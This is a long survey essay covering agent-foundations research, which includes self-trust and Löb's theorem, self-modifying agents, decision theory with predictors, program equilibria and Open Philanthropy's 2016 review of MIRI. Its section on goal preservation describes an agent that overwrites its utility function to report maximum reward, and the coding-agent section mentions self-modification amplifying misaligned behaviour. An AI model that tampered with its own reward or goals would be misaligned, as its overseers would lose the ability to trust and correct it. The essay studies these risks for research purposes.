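3. By assumption, a group that can verify its trustworthiness cooperates.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that verified cooperation leads to cooperation, so the group is trustworthy.
5. The group can follow steps 1 to 4 itself, so it can verify that it is trustworthy.
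6. By the assumption again, the group cooperates.

This is simpler than the usual direct proof of Löb's theorem, which constructs a sentence about its own provability. It also assumes less about the reasoner. The usual proof requires inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B", but someone who is 90% sure of each premise may be only 80% sure of B. Step 2 above needs only the rule that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A.

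In *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025), Demski argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because it can depend on whether a program reasons in arithmetic or in a slightly stronger system, a difference that shouldn't matter much to someone who is confident in both. Demski hopes that Payor's lemma will lead to a general way of making decisions under uncertainty but has not yet found one. Most of this work consists of short forum posts, and it has not yet produced a theory of when to trust a successor. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* lists seven posts from February 2023 to March 2026. The latest, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, is also about cooperation between programs.

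### When an agent keeps its goals

Even if an agent can trust its successor's reasoning, the successor may have different goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will usually try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self is still pursuing them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this argument holds. In the paper's model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other picks either the rule for choosing actions or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step.

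They give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility function rewards winning, but a bug lets it type a command that replaces this function with one that always returns the maximum. Suppose it has ten games left, each worth one point if it wins. It will win six if it keeps trying, and none if it types the command, because it will no longer care about winning. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

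| How the agent evaluates the future | Value of typing the command | Value of playing on |
|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then | 10 | 6 |
| By its present utility function, ignoring how the command will change its play | 6 | 6 |
| By its present utility function, allowing for how the command will change its play | 0 | 6 |

The first agent types the command. The second is indifferent, so any small benefit could lead it to type the command too. AIXI's rule leads to the same mistake about the button on the robot's casing. Only the third agent has a reason to leave its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of using it and evaluates them by its current utility function.

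Bill Hibbard had proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. As Everitt and colleagues point out, this shows only that one of the agent's best policies keeps its utility function. They prove, in essence, that all of its best policies do, which is more useful for safety because it doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties. The agent also needs no penalty for changing itself, so it can still make harmless improvements, such as running the same calculations faster.

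These agents always choose the best action by their own estimates, however much calculation that takes, so they never have to rely on a proof whose correctness they can't establish, and Löb's theorem does not affect them. Everitt and colleagues also assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on its self-modifications. This excludes cases where other agents read its code and respond to it, and those responses can give the agent a reason to replace its decision theory. An agent that reliably keeps its goals will also keep any that its designers specified wrongly.

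### Stable but self-defeating agents

Successive versions of an agent can share a utility function and still fail to cooperate. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (2026) treats an agent's selves at different times as players in a game, each choosing the best action given its beliefs about what later selves will do. In one informal example, Dean stays up late working because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he were rested.

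Suppose an agent can take 0, 1 or 2 points each day, and values each day's points 10% less than the previous day's. Each day's self expects later selves to take 1 point a day if every self before them has done so, and to take nothing forever otherwise. Taking 1 point today is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10. Taking 2 points today is worth only 2, because nothing will follow. So every self takes 1 point, and its expectations about the others are correct. If they had all taken 2 points, the total would have been 20.

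The threat that supports such a pattern is weak, because if one self did take 2 points, the next would have no good reason to take nothing. Game theorists often exclude threats that nobody would want to carry out. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* resists this, because people sometimes carry out punishments that cost them more than they gain. It conjectures that a shared identity, such as being a recovering alcoholic who doesn't drink, could let an agent's selves trust one another without working through such calculations. The conjecture is still unproved, and the post describes its example agent as "obtusely dumb", but the example shows that an agent can keep its goals, predict itself correctly and still do badly.

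### From proofs to benchmark tests

Machine learning researchers have worked separately on self-improvement, and their work also began with proofs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces it to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. The program can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Like the third chess agent, it uses its current utility function to evaluate changes to that function. If it could justify a new proof searcher only by assuming that its own proofs are always correct, it would face the Löbian obstacle.

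Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement for proof because they considered it impossible to meet in practice. For example, whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on how the underlying language model was trained and on the task. They instead tested each change on coding problems.

Their system starts with one simple agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. The language model stays fixed, and the agent improves by rewriting the code around it. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes into the archive and usually attempts another 50 tasks. On SWE-bench,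 which tests agents on changes to real Python projects, the most promising versions attempt 200 in all.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These runs used the older models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, so the improvements are more informative than the scores. The system had found ways to edit files more precisely and to choose the best of several attempts at a task. These changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5%.

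Some changes failed. The system discarded versions that could no longer edit code, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. Keeping an archive let the search continue despite such setbacks. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, a bad change made later improvements harder. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon levelled off. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent still scored below the leading closed-source systems.

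Replacing proofs with tests produced a system that works and also avoided the Löbian obstacle. No agent has to establish that its own reasoning is reliable, because a fixed program outside the agents runs the tests and manages the archive. However, a test covers only the tasks in it. A new version that fails badly on one task in 1,000 has about an 82% chance of completing 200 tests without such a failure. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to exaggerate progress. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full set.

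The tests also measure coding ability, not what an agent is trying to achieve. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misaligned behaviour. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

A version's score may also be a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor to this work, therefore searches using a measure that covers all of an agent's descendants. Other recent systems, including Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, so a mistake in one version can affect how all later versions make changes.

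## Decision theory when others can predict the agent

An agent whose goals stay the same may still want to change how it makes decisions if someone else can predict what it will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left the box empty. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

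### Three ways to value a choice

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory all rank acts by expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write all three in this form, so that they differ only in the probability they use:

- Evidential decision theory uses P(outcome given act), the probability of the outcome on learning that the agent performs the act.
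- Causal decision theory uses P(outcome given do(act)). The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting the act from outside, so that everything the act causes changes with it and everything else stays the same.
- Functional decision theory uses P(outcome given do(procedure outputs act)). This sets the output of the agent's decision procedure, and everything that depends on that output changes too, including the choices of exact copies and the forecasts of anyone with an accurate model of the procedure.

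An evidential agent reasons that if it one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it two-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes only box B.

A causal agent treats the contents of box B as settled. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor usually expects this, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

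A functional agent reaches the same figures as the evidential agent, $990,000 and $11,000, for a different reason. When it imagines its procedure giving a different answer, it imagines the prediction changing as well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and add 6,288 to 1,048, both show 7,336, although neither affects the other.

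The functional and evidential theories disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people both enjoy smoking and develop a fatal cancer. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on the act or the decision procedure. Some defenders of evidential theory reply that an agent who notices its own craving already has that evidence, so choosing to smoke tells it nothing more about the lesion.

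In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, functional decision theory differs from both causal and evidential decision theory. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. She can tell with 99% accuracy whether the hitchhiker will pay. Once in the city, a functional agent would pay, but causal and evidential agents would see no reason to, so the driver usually leaves them to die. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the expected loss is $10,990 for an agent who would pay and $990,000 for one who wouldn't.

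### What a causal agent would turn itself into

Suppose a causal agent can rewrite its code at 7 pm, and expects a predictor to read the code at 8 pm and then set up Newcomb's problem. Because the rewrite will affect the prediction, the agent calculates that becoming a one-boxer is worth $990,000 and remaining a two-boxer only $11,000, so it makes itself a one-boxer. It can do this without giving up causal reasoning, because the rewrite is an ordinary act with good effects.

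Suppose a second predictor read the code at 6 pm. Nothing the agent does at 7 pm can affect her prediction, so it arranges to keep two-boxing in her game. If she foresaw this, she left box B empty. The agent's successor therefore one-boxes with predictors who examined it after 7 pm and two-boxes with those who examined the original agent. The Arbital wiki entry *Son of CDT* says that such a successor treats the time of its creation as having "magical significance".

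Causal decision theory is not reflectively stable in a world with predictors, because an agent that uses it would choose to replace it, though not with functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against the causal theory because they think a correct theory should endorse its own use. They acknowledge that some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to stop being rational. Whoever is right, a designer who built a self-modifying agent to use causal decision theory could not rely on the agent to keep using it.

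### Cases against the older theories

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, looked for problems where the causal answer would seem wrong even to people who two-box. In one, taken from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has perfectly predicted whether she will choose Damascus or Aleppo, and has already decided to wait for her in that city. She values her life at $1,000. Someone offers to sell her, for $1, a coin whose toss even Death can't predict.

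If she buys the coin and lets it decide, she has an even chance of surviving, which is worth $499 after subtracting the coin's price. If she doesn't, she will certainly die. Under the causal theory, she still shouldn't buy it, because Death's location is already fixed. At least one of the cities therefore has at least a 50% chance of being safe, and going there appears to be worth at least $500.

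In another case, the traveller can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. Anyone who dies there talks with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. The possible results, in dollars, are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing gives the worst result wherever Death is, so no standard version of causal decision theory permits it. But Death is always where the traveller goes, so she can only get 500 by climbing or 0 by choosing either of the other options. Evidential and functional decision theory therefore both recommend climbing.

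Oesterheld and Conitzer's "Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists" (2021) shows how this kind of reasoning can lose money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would leave, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain money, so a buyer who follows causal decision theory always thinks one of them has at least a 50% chance of holding $3, and pays $1 for it. But the chosen box holds money only when the seller predicted wrongly, which happens 25% of the time. The box is therefore worth 75 cents on average, and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents per purchase.

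Levinstein and Soares also use an example to argue against the evidential theory. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to her asking for $1,000. He explains that he sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. An evidential agent pays, because people who pay on getting this letter turn out to have no termites. Causal and functional agents don't pay, because paying doesn't remove any termites and only changes which homeowners receive letters.

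*Cheating Death in Damascus* leaves open how functional decision theory should work out what would follow if a decision procedure gave a different answer from the one it actually gives. If the procedure is a fixed mathematical function, this means asking what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. Logical induction does not solve this problem, because it assigns probabilities to unproved claims without explaining what would be true if a false one held. The theory also needs a measure of when two procedures are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. It is well defined only when someone specifies what depends on the procedure's output, as the people who devise these decision problems do.

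### A referee's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the longer paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. Schwarz then published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*, separating his reasons for disagreeing with the theory from his reasons for not accepting the paper.

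Schwarz disagrees partly because of cases like blackmail. Suppose someone can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Schwarz thinks they should obviously pay. The functional theory advises refusing, because people who would refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed, but Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The example also requires a blackmailer who is extraordinarily good at avoiding people who would refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is better on average only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than about one in a million of them.

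Schwarz also questions the claim that functional agents do better. Among people who are being blackmailed, he argues, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Functional agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they are blackmailed. He grants that an engineer designing an agent would count this, but thinks the engineer could instead build a causal agent that is proud enough to hate giving in, or that cares about others. Such an agent would refuse blackmail and cooperate with its twin, though it would still two-box.

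In another of his cases, someone is deciding whether to have children and knows that doing so would make their life miserable. They believe their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, they would probably not exist. They prefer a miserable life to none, so according to the theory, they should have children.

Schwarz did not accept the paper, mostly because of problems with its clarity and rigour. Yudkowsky and Soares needed to explain how to reason from an impossible supposition, because in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, but they did not. They said that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected value from simpler rules about preference, also covers their theory, but Schwarz doubts that impossible suppositions meet its conditions. He also found that they discussed rival theories superficially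 and overlooked similar earlier proposals. He says the rejection had nothing to do with their being outsiders, and that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

The publication of Levinstein and Soares's paper supports him on this, since the paper defends the same theory. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper and noted that philosophers had once voted the journal the second best in their field.

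One reader replied to Schwarz that the situations in which functional agents do worse are impossible with a perfect predictor and rare with a good one. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. He agreed that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but he would judge a theory by its results in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. Another reader suggested that a person being blackmailed might be only a hypothetical version of themselves inside the blackmailer's prediction, so refusing would protect the real one, but Schwarz was sure that he was real.

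*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and proposes treating functional decision theory as a theory of which commitments to make. This would remove much of the conflict, because causal theorists already agree that it is worth committing to one-box before the prediction. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* remarks that academic decision theorists have said little about the theory in public. Since then, at least some philosophical work has come to recognise functional decision theory as a position. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024), published in *Philosophers' Imprint*, cites it as one of the theories that agree with evidential theory about Newcomb's problem, though Levinstein had helped to develop it.

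### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied the engineer's question separately from the question of what is rational. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses an action. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Other researchers had described similar games since the 1980s.

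In a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code, one equilibrium is for both players to submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), an earlier version of Andrew Critch's paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, points out that this cooperation is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, the programs no longer match and both defect.

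*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász and others, came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and avoids this problem with a program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem, which prevents an agent from trusting its own proofs, makes two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which applies program equilibrium to learning agents, sets out the proof. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

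1. If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true.
2. The formal system can establish step 1 by examining FairBot's code. So it proves "if P is provable, then P".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, so no opponent can exploit it if the formal system proves only true statements. Two such programs can cooperate even if they are written differently, as long as each can prove what it needs about the other. But this FairBot may search through proofs of any length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length, and showed that they also cooperate if the limit is high enough.

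Caspar Oesterheld later found a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs play each other, each simulation can start another, but every level has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 20 levels on average. The program at the last level cooperates, and all the others copy it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) showed that this program and FairBot also cooperate with each other. According to that paper's reference list, a version of the FairBot paper appeared at a workshop at the 2014 AAAI conference.

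### What trial-and-error learners do

Developers don't give a decision theory to a system that learns how to act from data. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out what standard reinforcement learning methods do when others can predict them. In their motivating example, a self-driving car on trial chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving does better because it prevents accidents. If a company then makes all its cars careful, other drivers learn that they can safely cut these cars off, and journeys take longer than they did in the trial.

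In a Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Bell and colleagues also let it depend on the agent's policy, which is the agent's probability of choosing each action. They studied learners that keep a running estimate of each action's value, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes explore the others.

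In one repeated version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability q that the agent will one-box, but not its choice in each round. The predictor fills box B with probability q. A full box is worth 10 and taking the other box adds 5, so one-boxing earns 10q on average and two-boxing earns 10q + 5. The agent's overall average is 5 + 5q, which reaches its maximum of 10 if the agent always one-boxes. But when a learning agent nearly always one-boxes, its occasional two-boxing earns about 15, compared with about 10 for one-boxing, so it starts to two-box more often. This lowers the value of both actions, but two-boxing always stays 5 ahead. If the agent's policy converges, it two-boxes every time and earns 5.

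Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can only settle on a policy that is "ratifiable", a term from philosophical decision theory. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is the best available, given that the agent has that policy. At least one ratifiable policy always exists if rewards vary continuously with the policy, but it may be a bad one, as in Newcomb's problem. A learner that stops exploring could keep one-boxing, because it might never find out that two-boxing pays more.

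The result is different in the usual version of the problem, where the predictor foresees each action with fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. A learner that faced it repeatedly would learn to one-box, because one-boxing pays about $990,000 on average and two-boxing about $11,000. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) had already found that unmodified learners choose the option with the higher expected payoff in its own versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. So whether a learner behaves like a causal or an evidential agent can depend on whether the predictor foresees its exploratory moves. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose almost at random while someone with its code knows the probabilities.

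An agent's choice can also depend on the decision theory of whoever rewards it. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that maximise a score from an overseer. In Newcomb's problem, if the overseer scores each choice by evidential reasoning before anyone opens the opaque box, even an agent that uses causal decision theory will take only that box, because doing so causes a higher score.

Some learners never settle on a policy. Suppose an agent chooses between two cities and earns 10 if it avoids Death and nothing otherwise, and Death uses knowledge of the agent's policy to predict where it will go. The best policy is to choose each city half the time. This is also the only ratifiable policy, meaning the only one the agent would have no reason to change given that Death has predicted it. But an ε-greedy learner, a common kind, almost always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, so it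 can't settle on an even mixture.

Another kind of learner, called softmax, chooses actions more often the higher their estimates are, and gradually becomes less random. It can settle on a mixture. In simulations of an uneven version of the Damascus problem, it reliably settled on the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, if its randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues proved that softmax learners almost surely never settle in a three-action problem they constructed. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is an even mixture, and whenever a learner gets close to it, its experience tends to push it away.

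Bell and colleagues suspect, but could not prove, that ε-greedy learners keep switching from one favourite action to another forever in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent chooses moves with the same probabilities as the agent and a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. In five simulated runs, the learners switched in cycles that kept getting longer.

Their results cover only learners that estimate the value of actions. A method that estimated the value of whole policies could in principle learn to one-box, though they did not know how practical such a method would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. For simple Newcomb-like problems with a single state, it implements the kind of agent Vanessa Kosoy proposed, which prepares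 for the worst case its hypotheses allow.

### Cooperation from a similarity signal

Program equilibrium would be hard to achieve with neural networks, because at least one network would have to take as input another network as large as itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (NeurIPS 2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues instead give each player only a single number that measures how different the two policies are.

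Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player submits a threshold and receives a reported difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. A player cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than their threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate.

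Suppose one player lowers their threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so that player cooperates 80% of the time, but the other player's cooperation also falls, to 90%. Defecting 20% of the time raises the first player's average payoff by 0.2, but the other player's defections lower it by 0.3, so it falls from 3 to 2.9. But always defecting is also an equilibrium, so a similarity signal makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

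Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, a signal of this kind can support every outcome that full access to each other's code can, including very unequal ones. But if the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for exact copies and meets one further condition, the best equilibrium in games like the prisoner's dilemma gives both players the same payoff.

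They then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. Each network's action was a mathematical function, which counted as more cooperative the closer it was to a given target. Full cooperation was worth −1 to each player and full defection −5. The networks took turns training against each other, each to improve only its own payoff. In 26 runs that began with random networks, the networks generally ended up in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26.

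In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught it to cooperate with similar opponents and defect against different ones. After the networks trained against each other in pairs, 26 of the 28 pairs still partly cooperated, and the average payoff was −2.77. The pairs had cooperated almost fully at first, so training against each other removed some of what they had learned. Random networks are also a poor substitute for a skilled opponent trying to exploit a similarity signal.

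*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) extends the idea to language models and calculates how similar two players must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, for cooperation to be the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. Similarity must exceed 1/5 if mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets nothing. If the payoffs for mutual cooperation and lone defection rise to 10 and 11, the threshold falls to 1/10.

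### How the two papers fitted NeurIPS

Both papers turned a philosophical puzzle into a question machine learning researchers already asked. Bell and colleagues asked whether standard algorithms converge, and to what, which researchers have long studied for ordinary environments. NeurIPS lists their paper under the keywords "Theory" and "Reinforcement Learning and Planning". Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues asked how to get separately trained networks to cooperate, and proposed a training method that they tested with a control group and repeated runs.

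Neither paper depends on settling which choice is rational. Bell and colleagues call a policy optimal if it earns the most reward, and show that a learner may not reach it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues take the point of view of the people who submit the policies, who are in an ordinary game because the policy they choose causes the other player's policy to respond differently. Neither paper needs an account of impossible suppositions, because each problem's definition specifies how the world responds to every policy.

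Experiments probably mattered less than this choice of question. Bell and colleagues ran small simulations to illustrate their theorems. The FairBot paper also proves theorems, about the prisoner's dilemma, but its programs search for proofs and learn nothing from data, and it went to a workshop. Two papers are too few to show which of these differences reviewers cared about. But Bell and colleagues' project had support from a 2018 AI Safety Camp, and their title includes Newcomb's name, so neither a link to AI safety nor decision-theory vocabulary was enough to keep a paper out of NeurIPS.

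## Why the papers seldom reach machine learning conferences

Agent foundations research could be missing from machine learning conferences because reviewers reject it, because researchers don't submit it, or both. Conferences don't report rejections for subjects this small. The best evidence about reviewers comes from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker deciding how much money to give MIRI, asked computer scientists to review some of MIRI's papers.

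### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy was considering about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It found MIRI's work hard to judge, because the work often fell outside any academic subfield and few people clearly had the background to assess it. So it arranged reviews of five papers or results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. It asked MIRI to favour newer staff, partly to see what an additional researcher might contribute and partly to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, who was one of its own advisers. The five were:

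- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* by Fallenstein and Kumar, on getting a logic to reason about a copy of itself
- *Inductive Coherence* by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, on assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, on predicting computations whose results arrive later and later
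- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Kosoy on approximation algorithms
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It asked these outside reviewers about novelty, technical quality and clarity, much as a conference would, and how long someone else would need to get similar results. It asked the advisers mainly whether the work would make AI safer.

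Daniel Dewey, who handled Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and had many conversations with its staff. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

### The verdict on each paper

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did best. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding a qualified reviewer and commissioned only one outside report, which appears in its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer praised the writing but complained mainly that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on a real self-updating program. Both advisers who reviewed the paper thought it was a real step forward but doubted that future AI systems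 would face the problem it addressed. One rated it about as promising as other safety research, and the other less promising than usual.

*Inductive Coherence* gives an algorithm whose probabilities improve the longer it runs and eventually obey the laws of probability. One outside reviewer found the paper's theorems correct but not very interesting. The algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, growing roughly like 2^(2ⁿ), which is about four billion steps when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. Someone who stopped the algorithm early also couldn't tell how far its current answer was from the final one. The reviewer had looked briefly at a few other MIRI papers and thought their authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The second outside reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples where the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities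 and earlier ones did not.

An adviser thought *Inductive Coherence* was much better written than the average conference submission. But its guarantee is about what a system will eventually believe, and the adviser wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably now. A system could meet the guarantee and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake given more computing time.

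The third published paper, *Asymptotic Convergence*, studies how a learner should choose among forecasters when answers take longer and longer to arrive. For example, if the answer to the nth question arrives 2ⁿ steps after the question, the learner has seen only nine answers after 1,000 steps. The paper shows that no method can always keep up with the best forecaster under such delays. It also proves that if one forecaster makes the best possible predictions from the evidence so far, a learner can eventually match it.

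The first outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof that seemed fixable with considerable effort, and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. The second thought any competent graduate student could get them in "a day or two". The second reviewer also knew of no other work on unbounded delays, but the first listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback, including a 2013 ICML paper that allowed delays to grow without limit if they grew slowly enough. ICML had therefore already published work on a closely related problem, so something other than its subject made the paper an awkward fit.

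Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews, which Open Philanthropy did not publish. Open Philanthropy described the reviewed work overall as technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper a notable exception. After talking to its advisers, it compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

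Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. More tentatively, it concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund, especially if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the larger sum. It still made a grant partly because it was unsure of its assessment. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about the relevant questions longest and tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work drawing attention to the problem of aligning AI with human values, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

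### MIRI's forecasts and reply

Before the reviews began, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts of what the outside reviewers would think. He later published the forecasts with his reply to the reviews.

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
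| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Unimpressed, with gaps in the proof |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, correctly predicted that reviewers would find the mathematics easy and the purpose unclear, but he misjudged two other points. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10% chance of a good reception because it left out the connection to AI, but the outside reviewer judged it as a contribution to logic and liked it. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. One reviewer did, and Soares's colleague Jessica Taylor then posted clarifications to fill the gaps.

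Soares accepted many of the criticisms and agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling on its own. He was interested in how they fitted together. The method in the first respects logical relationships, so the probabilities of claims known to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 1. The method in the second learns patterns, for example that a distant digit of π is as likely to be a 3 as a 5. The simplest methods for these two tasks were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

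Soares disputed other points. One reviewer had asked why the paper on delays did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. He replied that this method fails on an example in the paper. The algorithm's doubly exponential running time did not bother him. He was comparing the algorithm with ideals such as Solomonoff's predictor, which no computer can run, so he saw any algorithm that a computer could run as progress.

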